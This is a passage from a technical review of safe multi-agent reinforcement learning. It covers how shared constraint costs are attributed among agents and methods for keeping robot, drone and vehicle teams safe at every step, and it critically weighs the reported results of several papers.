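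*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* gives each agent its own constraints and Lagrange multipliers, although other agents' actions still affect whether it meets those constraints. In *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, Chang, Xu and colleagues add uncertainty about the environment. They prove that a relaxed version of their problem has a solution, and their algorithm finds an exact equilibrium of the original problem when the relaxation is tight.

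### Tests on small games

Feng and colleagues report no experiments, and Chang and colleagues report one, in a grid world. Alatur and colleagues tested coordinate ascent on two games with known transition probabilities. In the first, two agents crossed a 4 × 4 grid in six steps and had to keep the expected number of collisions below 0.1. Coordinate ascent ended with one collision in about 10% of runs, while under one solution of the dual problem the agents collided every time. The second game had eight agents, two states and two steps per episode, and the agents' average cost again settled close to the limit.

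Jordan and colleagues simulated two, four and eight factories that chose between clean, low-volume production and dirty, high-volume production. A tax penalised pollution, and a constraint kept total output high enough by limiting how often factories chose clean production. The learners approximately met this constraint. In a second simulation, energy producers sold power to a grid with five levels of demand, and on average they kept total supply within a limit.

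These games are small enough to store each policy as a table, and the convergence proofs by Alatur et al. and Jordan et al. cover only tabular policies. Jordan et al. leave neural networks and other function approximation to future work. MACPO and the other team methods described earlier train neural networks, but their agents share a reward, so those experiments don't test whether agents with different goals reach an equilibrium.

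## Which agent should be charged for a shared violation?

Three warehouse robots push a large payload towards a delivery point, and the payload hits an obstacle. The environment records one cost for the whole team, the depth of the collision, which measures how bad the violation was but not how much each robot's push contributed to it.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots pushing a payload past an obstacle. To clear it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three get the same penalty, all three have a reason to change what they do. In the paper's illustration, their corrections conflict and the payload stops moving. Cost credit assignment means working out how much each agent and each decision contributed to a cost, so that training changes the behaviour that caused it.

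Some shared limits don't raise this problem. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), a group of buildings shares a cap on the total electricity it draws from the grid. Each building's use is known, so the system can charge each one for its own part. Nobody can measure each robot's part in a collision in the same way.

### Which agent, and which moment?

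If three robots act for 500 steps, any of their 1,500 decisions could have caused a collision at the end. The cost of the collision can be divided among the robots, which is called attribution among agents, and between earlier and later steps, which is called attribution over time.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, work on attribution over time for a single agent. An agent breaks the rule "don't touch lava after you touch grass" only when it touches the lava, but stepping on the grass set up the violation. They train a network to give each earlier step a cost ĉₜ, so that these costs add up to a predicted cost for the whole run:

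Ĉ = ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ + … + ĉ_(T−1)

Agents trained with predicted costs broke the rules up to four times less often than agents trained with the standard cost function, and they earned similar reward. The method cannot divide a cost among several agents.

An ordinary critic already attributes some of a collision's cost to earlier actions, because its predicted cost rises when a push makes a collision likely, before the payload hits anything.

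### Charging everyone equally

The simplest rule divides a team cost of c equally, charging each of N agents c/N. Many programs instead charge each agent the full c. This changes only the scale, so the multiplier can compensate.

Charging every agent equally for a violation doesn't, on average, discourage actions that had no effect on it. Policy-gradient methods make an action less likely if higher charges tend to follow it than follow the alternatives. If robot B's push has no effect on the collision, B's average charge is the same whether it pushes or holds still, so on average its policy doesn't change.

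B's charge is noisy because the other robots' behaviour moves it up and down in every batch of data. Suppose each of N agents adds an independent amount to the cost, with equal variance. The total then has N times the variance of one agent's part, so each agent needs about N times as much data to measure its own effect as precisely as it could alone. Collecting that much data may be feasible for a team of three but probably isn't for a team of 400.

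Giving each agent its own multiplier doesn't help if all the multipliers respond to the same total. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried this with three buildings under one grid limit. The multipliers started equal and stayed equal, and the results were identical to those with a single multiplier.

### Counterfactuals and Shapley values

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), a 2018 method, reduces the noise by comparing what an agent did with what it might have done. Written for costs, agent i's charge is:

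Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, (b, a₋ᵢ))

Q(s, a) is the expected total cost after the joint action a. The second term, called a baseline, keeps the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ fixed and varies agent i's own action b according to its policy. The baseline doesn't depend on what agent i actually did, so subtracting it removes noise without changing the average direction of the update.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the agents join the team in a random order. Each pays the amount by which its arrival raises the cost, averaged over all possible orders:

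φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

S runs over all groups that exclude agent i, and v(S) is the cost if the agents in S act as they did while the others take some default action. If the cost is zero when every agent takes its default action, the charges add up to the team's cost.

Suppose robots A, B and C each push with probability one half and otherwise hold still. If A and at least one other robot push, the payload hits the obstacle, which incurs a cost of 6. The last column of the table shows how much higher each robot's average cost is when it pushes than when it holds still.

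| Rule | Charges to A, B, C when all push | Average extra charge for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Counterfactual baseline | 3, 0, 0 | 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 4, 1, 1 | 2.5, 1, 1 |

A raises the expected cost by 4.5 when it pushes, while B and C each raise it by 1.5. The equal split and the counterfactual baseline both preserve this three-to-one ratio. Shapley values divide each collision's cost exactly but lower the ratio to 2.5 to one, so a fair division of a collision's cost is not necessarily the best signal for preventing future collisions.

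The counterfactual charges look unfair when all three agents push. B and C receive no charge because neither could have prevented the collision alone, although together they could have. They still learn to push less from the runs in which only one of them pushes along with A.

Counterfactual baselines and Shapley values both require information that a record of the run doesn't contain. A counterfactual baseline requires a critic that is accurate for joint actions the team rarely takes. Shapley values require a default action, and holding still may not be neutral for a robot carrying part of a load. They also require a cost for every group of robots, and there are 8 groups for three robots and more than a million for twenty.

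Researchers designed these methods to assign credit for reward. Zheng and colleagues describe both COMA and STAS this way. STAS, a 2023 method, spreads a run's total reward over time and then uses Shapley values to divide it among agents. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also divides reward, using another concept from cooperative games. The formulas work equally well with costs, but Zheng and colleagues included none of these methods in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether SafeDiSTL would beat a counterfactual baseline.

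### Building the division into the critic

Another option is to give the critic a separate part for each agent from the start. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CMIX*, do this for constraints. They turn every requirement, including a minimum level of reward, into a margin that must be at least zero. Each agent i estimates its own value Qᵢᵒ for each requirement o, and a mixing network combines these into a team value:

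Qᵒ = fᵒ(Q₁ᵒ, …, Q_Nᵒ), where fᵒ never falls when one of its inputs rises

After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network. Each chooses its actions to make its own smallest value as large as possible.

This local rule can misjudge a good division of labour. Suppose two vehicles must together meet one requirement on data rate and another on delay, and the mixing network adds their values. Vehicle 1 has values of 4 and −1, and vehicle 2 has −1 and 4. The team meets both requirements with a margin of 3 on each. But each vehicle's smallest value is −1, and these add up to −2, which wrongly indicates that the team failed. CMIX adds the squared difference between the team's smallest margin (3) and this sum (−2) to its training loss to bring the two closer together.

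Liu and colleagues tested CMIX in a grid game where agents had to get past moving blockers, avoid traps and keep their average cost at 0.3 or less. CMIX met the cost limit when each requirement had its own mixing network, and slightly exceeded it when all requirements shared one. In a simulated network of 30 to 60 vehicles, both versions met the limit on average delay and none of the other methods did, though only one of the other learning methods took the constraints into account during training. The extra loss term helped in the grid game but made the version with separate networks worse in the vehicle task.

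The mixing rule also prevents the critic from representing cases where an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what the others do. Suppose the three robots can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but must all choose the same side. Left is safer for A if the others go left, and more dangerous if they go right.

A critic with one term for each pair of agents can help identify which agents to charge for a shared violation. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) sums reward and cost values over all pairs, using the same networks for every pair. In its experiments, teams of up to ten agents (45 pairs) had to reach target positions under pairwise constraints. The paper reports better trade-offs between reward and constraints than methods trained at fixed weights. The method also uses counterfactual credit,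 but for the reward rather than the costs. Its theory assumes independent transitions, like the result for zero-sum games in the previous section. Robots pushing one payload break this assumption, since each push moves the object that the others are pushing.

### Large groups of interchangeable agents

In a busy shipping lane, congestion depends on how many ships are in a zone, not on which ships they are. If n ships in the zone cause a cost of C(n), a simple charge for each of them is:

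C(n) − C(n − 1)

Suppose a zone with room for 10 ships holds 12, and the cost is the number of ships over the limit, which is 2. Removing any one of the 12 would lower the cost by 1, so each of them is charged 1 and ships elsewhere are charged nothing. If the whole region has 100 ships, an equal split would charge each one 0.02, including those outside the zone.

*Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population* (Ling, Singh and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which agents affect one another only through such counts. It reports that standard Lagrangian methods perform poorly because these methods don't identify the agents that contribute most to a violation. The paper's own method, fictitious multi-agent reinforcement learning, is designed to identify them. In tests on maritime traffic and vehicle network routing, it kept violations low and needed much less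 data than the best earlier methods. Counts are less useful for the payload, because it matters which side each robot pushes from.

### How SafeDiSTL divides a cost

SafeDiSTL starts from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "always keep the payload clear of every obstacle". Each part j of the requirement has a margin gⱼ, for example the distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. The robustness of a run is its smallest margin at any step:

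ρ = min over all t and j of gⱼ(sₜ₊₁)

A negative ρ means a violation. The cost of the run is −ρ in that case and 0 otherwise, so it equals the depth of the worst violation.

To assign this cost to particular steps, the method tracks the worst violation so far and records a cost only when a new violation exceeds it. If the violation depths over five steps are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, the increments Δc are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.6 and 0. They add up to 0.8, the depth of the worst violation.

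The next step divides each increment among the agents. The simulator must be differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the rest of the run. For each agent i and step t, SafeDiSTL calculates:

zᵢₜ = ‖∂(−ρ̃) / ∂aᵢₜ‖

wᵢₜ = zᵢₜ / (z₁ₜ + … + z_Nₜ)

charge to agent i at step t = N × Δcₜ × wᵢₜ

The sensitivity z is how much a small change in the agent's action would change the violation, and w is the agent's share. The method uses a smoothed robustness ρ̃ here because the exact minimum depends on only one moment.

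Suppose the increment is 0.6 and the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The charges are 3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.44 for one robot and 0.18 for each of the others. Their mean is 0.6, so the division preserves the size of the increment.

A critic then predicts each agent's future charges, so earlier actions can take later violations into account. The multiplier still depends on the average undivided cost, so it responds to a violation even if the cost is divided poorly among the agents. Costs that belong to a single robot keep their own multipliers.

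With the running maximum, once the payload has hit an obstacle to a depth of 0.8, further collisions in the same run add no penalty unless they are deeper.

### How much of the gain comes from attribution?

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAPPO, which ignores the constraints, on three tasks, training each method with six random seeds. In the transport task, three robots pushed a package around one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, four agents had to pass through two staggered gaps while staying close enough together to keep their communication network connected.

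The table shows how often the team reached its goal without any violation. The last column comes from tests that kept SafeDiSTL's running-maximum cost but charged all agents equally. Its two figures are for updating the multiplier with fixed steps and with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size.

| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL | Equal charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
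| Transport, 1 obstacle | 8.8% | 0% | 7.0% | 35.6% | 0.2%, 5.6% |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 2.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.2% | 0.2%, 4.1% |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 1.0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 0%, 0.6% |
| Navigation | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 43.9% | 2.6%, 0.4% |

In transport, SafeDiSTL's rate was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian. The ratio was smallest in the test with three obstacles, where SafeDiSTL violated the clearance requirement in more than 80% of runs. SafeDiSTL's rate in that test was 3.5%, against 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.3 points across SafeDiSTL's seeds.

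The paper's reported 11.1% improvement in navigation is a gain of 11.1 percentage points over MAPPO-Lagrangian, or about a third in relative terms. SafeDiSTL did better overall because it reached the goal in 71.9% of runs, compared with 53.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the network connected slightly more often, in 56.6% of runs against 54.7%.

The tests in which robots were charged equally give the most direct evidence about attribution. With one obstacle, these teams kept the package clear in about 75% of runs but reached the goal in only 0.5% or 8.4%, which fits the idea that equal penalties leave the robots deadlocked. SafeDiSTL kept the package clear in 82.0% of runs and reached the goal in 42.2%.

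But MAPPO-Lagrangian also gives every agent the same shared cost, and in navigation it did far better than the equal-charge versions. Unlike them, it trains a separate network for each agent, updates the agents in turn and records a cost at every step of a violation. Equal charging therefore can't be the only reason for the very low figures in the last column, and comparing SafeDiSTL with those figures may overstate the value of attribution.

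In the traffic task, attribution didn't raise throughput. Six agents controlled how many vehicles could enter a shared central area, which was supposed to hold at most about 8,786. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO, which was 50% more than MACPO (47.6%) and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian (42.5%). But with equal charges and fixed multiplier steps, the agents completed 78.6% as many trips as MAPPO. The central area was then over its limit for 0.5% as long as under MAPPO, compared with 0.3% for SafeDiSTL.

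The gain over MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in the traffic task therefore probably comes from the running-maximum cost or other parts of the design. Equal charges may suit this task because a vehicle takes up the same space in the central area whichever region it comes from. The results also depended heavily on how the multiplier was set. With Adam, the equal-charge team moved as much traffic as MAPPO and exceeded the limit for just as long.

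### Influence is not blame

SafeDiSTL depends on derivatives of the simulator, which may be hard to get when objects collide or slide against each other. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by rerunning the simulation with slightly changed actions. In the transport task, three robots each choose two force values at each of 500 steps, so a simple version would need 3,000 extra simulations for every full-length run.

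The shares also don't reflect whether a robot is causing the violation or resisting it. Suppose robot A pushes the payload towards the obstacle and robot B pushes it away, and a small change in either push would have an effect of the same size. If their shares are 0.4 each and the third robot's is 0.2, A and B are each charged 0.72 for an increment of 0.6, even though B is resisting the collision. Training can partly correct this, because B's charges fall in runs where it pushes away harder and the collision is shallower. But the method keeps only the size of the original derivative, and so discards the information about which way B should push.

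Similarly, in navigation, the violation depends on the widest gap in the chain of agents, so the two agents on either side of that gap receive most of the charge. Both have about the same influence on the distance between them, even if one raced ahead while the other kept a sensible pace.

Timing creates another bias. Suppose A sets a heavy payload on a collision course, but B has the most influence when it hits several seconds later. B receives most of the charge, and B's critic passes it back to B's earlier actions. A's critic predicts only A's charges, so it doesn't count the cost that A caused for B. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total cost doesn't make the update an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Equal charges are noisier, but they don't have this bias.

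Sensitivity also measures only the effect of small changes. A robot standing a metre from the payload may have been the only one able to prevent the collision, by driving over and blocking the payload. A slight change to its movement would have made no difference, so its share is zero. That may be harmless in training if the other robots can learn to avoid the obstacle, but using the same shares to decide who is liable for the damage would be a serious mistake.

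### Charging the agent that can yield most cheaply

When two robots meet in a narrow corridor, each contributes equally to a possible collision. If one carries an urgent package and the other is on its way to collect one, the second should give way, because it loses less by waiting. Cao and colleagues therefore choose the shares that give the highest total reward, whoever caused the cost. Agent i pays this price per unit of the shared cost:

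price for agent i = N × λ × ρᵢ

Here λ is the common multiplier and ρᵢ is the agent's share. The shares add up to 1, and when they are equal, every agent's penalty is weighted by λ as usual. To adjust the shares, the method copies the current state of training several times, runs each copy for a few updates and estimates which change in the shares would raise the total reward. Safety filters also use responsibility shares, but to divide up corrections to actions instead of penalties in training.

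In the three-building test, each building earned reward for comfort, and the limit applied to electricity use above a cap. Two buildings were too cold under equal shares, so cooling them less would save electricity and make them more comfortable. In one run that Cao and colleagues examined in detail, these two received shares of 0.395 and 0.387, while the third, which tended to be too warm, received 0.218. Over three seeds, the total reward averaged −14.5 thousand, compared with −16.9 thousand under equal shares. The average cost stayed just within the limit in both cases.

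The improvement depended on the settings. Cao and colleagues also tried six nearby settings, such as running the copies for three updates instead of two. Three gave a lower reward than equal shares, and all six exceeded the electricity limit on average. In a driving task with four cars, where the limit was 1 safety event per thousand steps, learned shares reduced the rate from 1.02 to 0.89, but that difference is much smaller than the variation between seeds.

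The learned shares are also the same in every state, so in the corridor, the robot with the larger share would receive the larger penalty for a collision even when it was carrying the urgent package.

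## Can many agents be kept safe at every step?

Attributing a collision to the right agent helps a team learn, but the limit the team learns to meet still applies only to an average. Suppose 200 robots make 50 trips each per day, and the limit is 0.01 expected collisions per trip. The fleet can then average 100 collisions a day without breaking the limit. A limit of zero would in theory rule out collisions, but multiplier methods handle zero limits badly.

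A state-wise constraint has to hold at every step. Guaranteeing one requires a set of collision-free states and, for every state in the set, an action that keeps the system inside the set. Knowing which states are collisions isn't enough, because a crash can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres from a wall, it can no longer avoid the crash.

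### Barriers and filters

A control barrier function B gives each state a number, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. Let f(s, a) be the velocity of the state under action a, and let k be a positive constant. An action is allowed if:

∇B(s) · f(s, a) + kB(s) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which B changes. B can fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it nears zero, and it cannot fall at all once it reaches zero. If every state in the set has an allowed action and the system always takes one, the system never leaves the set.

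If a robot sets its own speed v and must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, then B is x − 1 at distance x, and the condition becomes v ≤ k(x − 1). With k = 0.5, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 5 metres away and at 0.5 m/s from 2 metres away, and it must stop at 1 metre.

A safety filter uses this condition to correct a learned policy. If the policy proposes action p, the filter solves:

minimise ‖a − p‖² subject to ∇B(s) · f(s, a) + kB(s) ≥ 0

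The filter leaves an allowed action unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest allowed action. If the robot proposes 3 m/s at a distance of 5 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s.

Finding B is the difficult part. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) calculates the closest distance two aircraft will ever reach if both do their best to stay apart, then subtracts the required separation to get B. Five numbers describe the pair: the relative position (two numbers), the relative heading and the two speeds. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A third aircraft would raise the count from five to nine. A grid with 50 points per variable would then have about six million times as many points, so in practice engineers calculate B for pairs.

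### When pairwise filters conflict

Suppose three vehicles are driving in a single lane. The middle one must accelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more to avoid being hit from behind, but must also brake at 0.2 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. No action does both, so the filter has no solution, although each pair could still avoid a collision if the third vehicle weren't there. The state is inside every pairwise safe set but outside the true safe set for the group. Control theorists call a region of such states a leaky corner.

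Part of the trouble in this example is that the middle vehicle has both duties. Each pair's condition depends on the difference in acceleration between the two vehicles. Both conditions hold if the middle vehicle keeps its speed, the rear one brakes by 0.5 and the front one accelerates by 0.2. An equal split doesn't work, because the middle vehicle would have to accelerate by 0.25 and brake by 0.1 at the same time. If shares can't be negative, the only division that works gives the middle vehicle no share in either duty. If the obstacle ahead is a wall, the middle vehicle has to brake by 0.2 and the rear one by 0.7.

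Choi and colleagues describe two ways for a pair to divide the duty. In the cooperative version, both agents solve the same problem:

minimise ‖aᵢ − pᵢ‖² + ‖aⱼ − pⱼ‖² subject to the barrier condition for the pair

Each robot then carries out its own part of the solution, so each has to know what the other proposed. If both can influence the gap equally, they share the correction equally. A designer could change the shares by weighting the two terms. If a robot with an urgent package had a weight of 3 and an empty one had a weight of 1, the robot with the package would make a quarter of the correction.

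In the non-cooperative version, each agent assumes that the other will do the worst thing possible, and takes full responsibility for safety. Neither agent has to trust the other, but the safe set is smaller, so the filter intervenes earlier.

### Adding a learned layer

Choi and colleagues' layered method uses learning to keep agents out of situations where filters conflict. They first calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which an agent can avoid another however badly that agent behaves. For small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, this range is 1 metre.

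If only one neighbour is inside the range, the agent can coordinate with that neighbour, and each of the others can keep clear of the agent on its own. Training therefore adds a penalty only when at least two neighbours are inside the range. The penalty is larger the further inside they are and the faster they approach. When acting, each agent filters its action against only its most urgent neighbour.

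The guarantee covers only pairs, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the neighbours' manoeuvres may interfere with one another. In the lane example, if the rear vehicle is the more urgent, the middle one accelerates by 0.25. The front vehicle accelerates by only 0.1, because it calculates its move as if the middle one will brake by 0.1. It needs to accelerate by 0.2 more than the middle one, but it accelerates by 0.15 less.

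Training isn't safe either, because the filter is off for the first half and the required separation then grows from zero to its final value. This lets the agents explore before the filter makes them cautious.

In simulation, Choi and colleagues trained policies with four drones and tested them with eight, whose starting points and goals lay in two parallel lines. Their method had no near-collisions, and every drone reached its goal. A hand-designed barrier function had near-collisions in 8.8% of the recorded data, and DGPPO, which learns its barrier functions, in 9.1%. The test had only 25 episodes per method. Having no near-collisions in 25 independent episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to 11% of episodes, at 95% confidence.

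Much of the improvement seems to come from training with the filter rather than from the penalty. In a harder test with six drones, drones using a policy trained without either had several neighbours inside the conflict range 21.9% of the time. Training with the filter cut this to 16.9%, and adding the penalty cut it to 15.1%.

The hardware test used three Crazyflie drones, which had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the new policy and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter, which was active during the flight, kept one drone away from the others and that drone missed a waypoint. The drones got their positions from a motion-capture system, not from their own sensors.

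Air taxis are harder to protect because they can't stop in mid-air, and at their normal speed they need a turning radius of about 570 metres. Choi and colleagues simulated two scenarios for the San Francisco Bay Area, with a required separation of 1,500 feet:

| Scenario and training | Travel time (s) | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 taxis merging, no filter or penalty | 675.6 | 0.055% |
| 8 taxis merging, filter only | 617.9 | 0.042% |
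| 8 taxis merging, filter and penalty | 450.5 | 0.021% |
| 16 taxis crossing, no filter or penalty | 987.4 | 0.058% |
| 16 taxis crossing, filter only | 780.5 | 0.129% |
| 16 taxis crossing, filter and penalty | 660.8 | 0.056% |

The full method was much faster in both scenarios, but it didn't eliminate near-collisions, and at the crossing it was hardly safer than training with neither. Some of the remaining near-collisions may have happened because the barrier condition assumes continuous control, but the taxis updated their actions once a second. Two taxis flying straight at each other at normal speed get 114 metres closer in that time.

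Airliners avoid the group problem differently. Their on-board collision-avoidance system, TCAS, is designed on the assumption that no more than two aircraft are in conflict at once, and earlier traffic-control decisions normally keep this true.

### Shields and contracts

A shield is similar to a filter but suits problems with finitely many states and actions. It uses a model of the environment to work out which joint actions could lead to a broken rule, and blocks them in advance.

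A central shield checks the agents' joint action, so it can allow every safe joint action. But, like any central controller, it must handle a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. It must also receive every agent's choice before any agent acts.

A factorised shield instead gives each agent its own list of allowed actions. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can block safe joint actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination of two 1s is unsafe. A central shield allows the other three combinations. A factorised shield allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does, so both agents must always choose 0. If the best joint action is for agent 1 to choose 1 and agent 2 to choose 0, the team cannot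 take it.

A contract restores the missing action by giving each agent an obligation. If agent 2 must always choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose either action. This is another way to divide the duty of avoidance, with all of it assigned to agent 2.

Adalat and colleagues write obligations in temporal logic, so an obligation can depend on what has happened so far. In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A factorised shield must account for a holder stepping off its plate, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. A contract obliges the holders to stay until the runner reaches the goal.

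Each agent relies on the others to meet their obligations, which could make the reasoning circular. To avoid this, the method checks the whole contract at once:

1. Check that the obligations together imply the team's safety rule.
2. Start with all states in which no agent has broken its obligation.
3. Delete a state if there is no set of action lists, one list per agent, for which every combination of listed actions leads only to remaining states.
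4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes. If the starting state is still there, the contract is valid.

A learning algorithm then tries valid contracts and favours those under which the team has recently earned more reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so every episode is safe, including the first. The proof requires a finite model that includes every possible transition, though not their probabilities. Each agent must also be able to work out its own list from what it observes. The team can reach the best safe policy only if some contract in the library permits it.

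Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six small environments. In three of them, no factorised shield could enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using factorised shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team with a shield. Valid contracts were rare; for a line of cars that had to keep safe gaps, the search found 22 among the 12,001 it tried.

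None of the tests had more than three learning agents. Contracts remove the need to communicate at every step, but the check in step 3 still covers joint states and joint actions, so its size grows exponentially with the number of agents. On the 7 × 4 grid of the door task, three agents can be arranged in about 22,000 ways, and ten in about 300 trillion.

### Moving along the edge of the safe set

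Filters have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which slows training. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, replace it with a direct matrix calculation. They write each constraint as h(s) ≤ 0 and add a slack variable μ, which is the margin that remains:

h(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

The solutions of this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The controller removes the part of each proposed movement that would take the state off the surface, and pulls the state back when small numerical errors cause it to drift. The closer μ is to zero, the more slowly it can shrink, much as with a barrier function. A learned planner sets a short-range target for each agent, and the fixed controller steers the agent towards it.

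Each agent applies the full constraint to its own movement, but the safety margin is sized on the assumption that both agents will brake. If two agents approach each other at a relative speed of 2 m/s and each can brake at 1 m/s², they need 1 metre to stop if both brake and 2 metres if only one does.

Guo and colleagues prove that a team that starts safe stays safe, but their assumptions exclude the hardest cases. They point out that, under these assumptions, an agent moving in two dimensions can have at most two constraints at their limits at once. The assumptions also rule out two such constraints when the agent's neighbours are directly in front and behind, because both constraints then act along the same line, so the proof doesn't cover the three vehicles in a lane.

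The proof also has a gap. The controller needs the rate at which each margin changes, and the proof assumes that an agent can work this out from its neighbours' positions and velocities. But the margin depends on the closing speed, so its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration, which the neighbour is choosing at the same moment.

In simulation the method still worked well. The table shows, for three of the six tasks, the percentage of agents that stayed safe and then the percentage that also reached their goals:

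| Task | No safety controller | Controller without planner | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out over goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Steered vehicles | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Drones in 3D | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |

The middle column shows that, without coordination, agents can stay safe but fail to reach their goals. In the first task, nearly half of the agents stayed safe but never arrived, often because they got stuck. With steered vehicles, the controller reduced the number of arrivals. The planner helped, but about a third of these vehicles still stayed safe without reaching their goals.

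Violations stayed below 2% during training. Guo and colleagues attribute them to discrete time steps, limited observation and each agent considering only its nearest neighbours. Training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for a filter that solved an optimisation problem at each step. Policies trained with three agents remained almost perfectly safe with up to 21. The method is less suitable for tasks that involve contact, such as jointly pushing a payload.

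### Learning what is safe

All these methods need a model, but DGPPO, the team version of CRPO mentioned earlier, doesn't. It trains a network to act as the barrier function, using only what each agent can observe nearby. If the network wrongly gives a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, the barrier condition no longer protects the agents. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, DGPPO had near-collisions in only 0.04% of the data with four drones, the number used in training. With eight drones the figure was 9.1%, so the learned barrier didn't carry over well to a larger group.

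Epigraph methods tackle a different difficulty. When a state changes from barely safe to doomed, the best achievable cost under the constraint jumps from a finite number to infinity, and neural networks are bad at learning such jumps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, add a variable z, which acts as a budget for the task cost, such as time or energy. Each plan gets the score:

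max( worst constraint value along the path, task cost − z )

A constraint value above zero is a violation. The smallest z for which some plan scores zero or less equals the lowest task cost of any safe plan. Suppose a robot has three plans:

| Plan | Task cost | Worst constraint value | Score at z = 5 | Score at z = 8 | Score at z = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
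| Go round | 8 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 12 | −2 | 7 | 4 | −2 |

The right budget is 8, because going round then has the lowest score. With a budget of 5, the unsafe plan has the lowest score, and with a budget of 20, the most cautious plan does. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. Setting the budget too low caused many more violations and reduced the cost only slightly, while setting it too high made the agents safer but raised the cost.

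Earlier epigraph methods tried random budgets during training, then searched for the right one at every step after deployment. Wang and colleagues calculate the budget during training, so the finished policy doesn't need it. Their method also learns a model of the environment from data. In simulated navigation and walking tasks, it had nearly the lowest cost and the fewest violations in every scenario.

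The theorems concern the exact score function, so they don't guarantee that a trained policy is safe. The paper's step-by-step formula for the score also discounts future violations, which its definition of the score doesn't do. Under the formula, a future violation still gives a positive score, but the score is smaller the further ahead the violation is.

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, learn the safe set and the task policy together. They prove that the exact version of their algorithm converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by safely changing only its own policy. The version for larger problems uses neural networks and only approximates this. An equilibrium may also miss part of the safe set. If two robots carry a heavy beam towards a wall and can stop it only by braking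 together, neither gains by braking alone, so the learner may settle on a policy in which neither brakes and treat the state as unsafe.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the theory guarantees | Model needed in advance | Safe during training? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered filters | Two cooperating agents stay apart | Equations of motion | No | Detours, and conflicts in larger groups |
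| Contract shields | The team's rule holds at every step | All possible transitions | Yes | A long search, and reward outside the library |
| Constraint manifolds | The team stays safe if constraints don't conflict (the proof has a gap) | Equations of motion | Almost | Agents that get stuck |
| DGPPO | Nothing for the trained networks | None | No | Collisions in larger groups |
| Epigraph method | Properties of the exact score only | None | No | Extra cost if the budget is too high |

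The stronger guarantees also depend on an accurate model. If engineers assume that a car can brake at 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 40 to 50 metres. A filter that starts to brake 40 metres from a wall will meet its barrier condition under the assumed model, but the car will hit the wall.

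## What do the benchmarks show, and why are results scarce?

Most groups tested the methods described earlier on their own tasks, so their results rarely show whether one method beats another. Shared test suites could solve this by giving everyone the same tasks, costs and limits. A few suites exist for teams of agents, but they help little when each agent has several limits.

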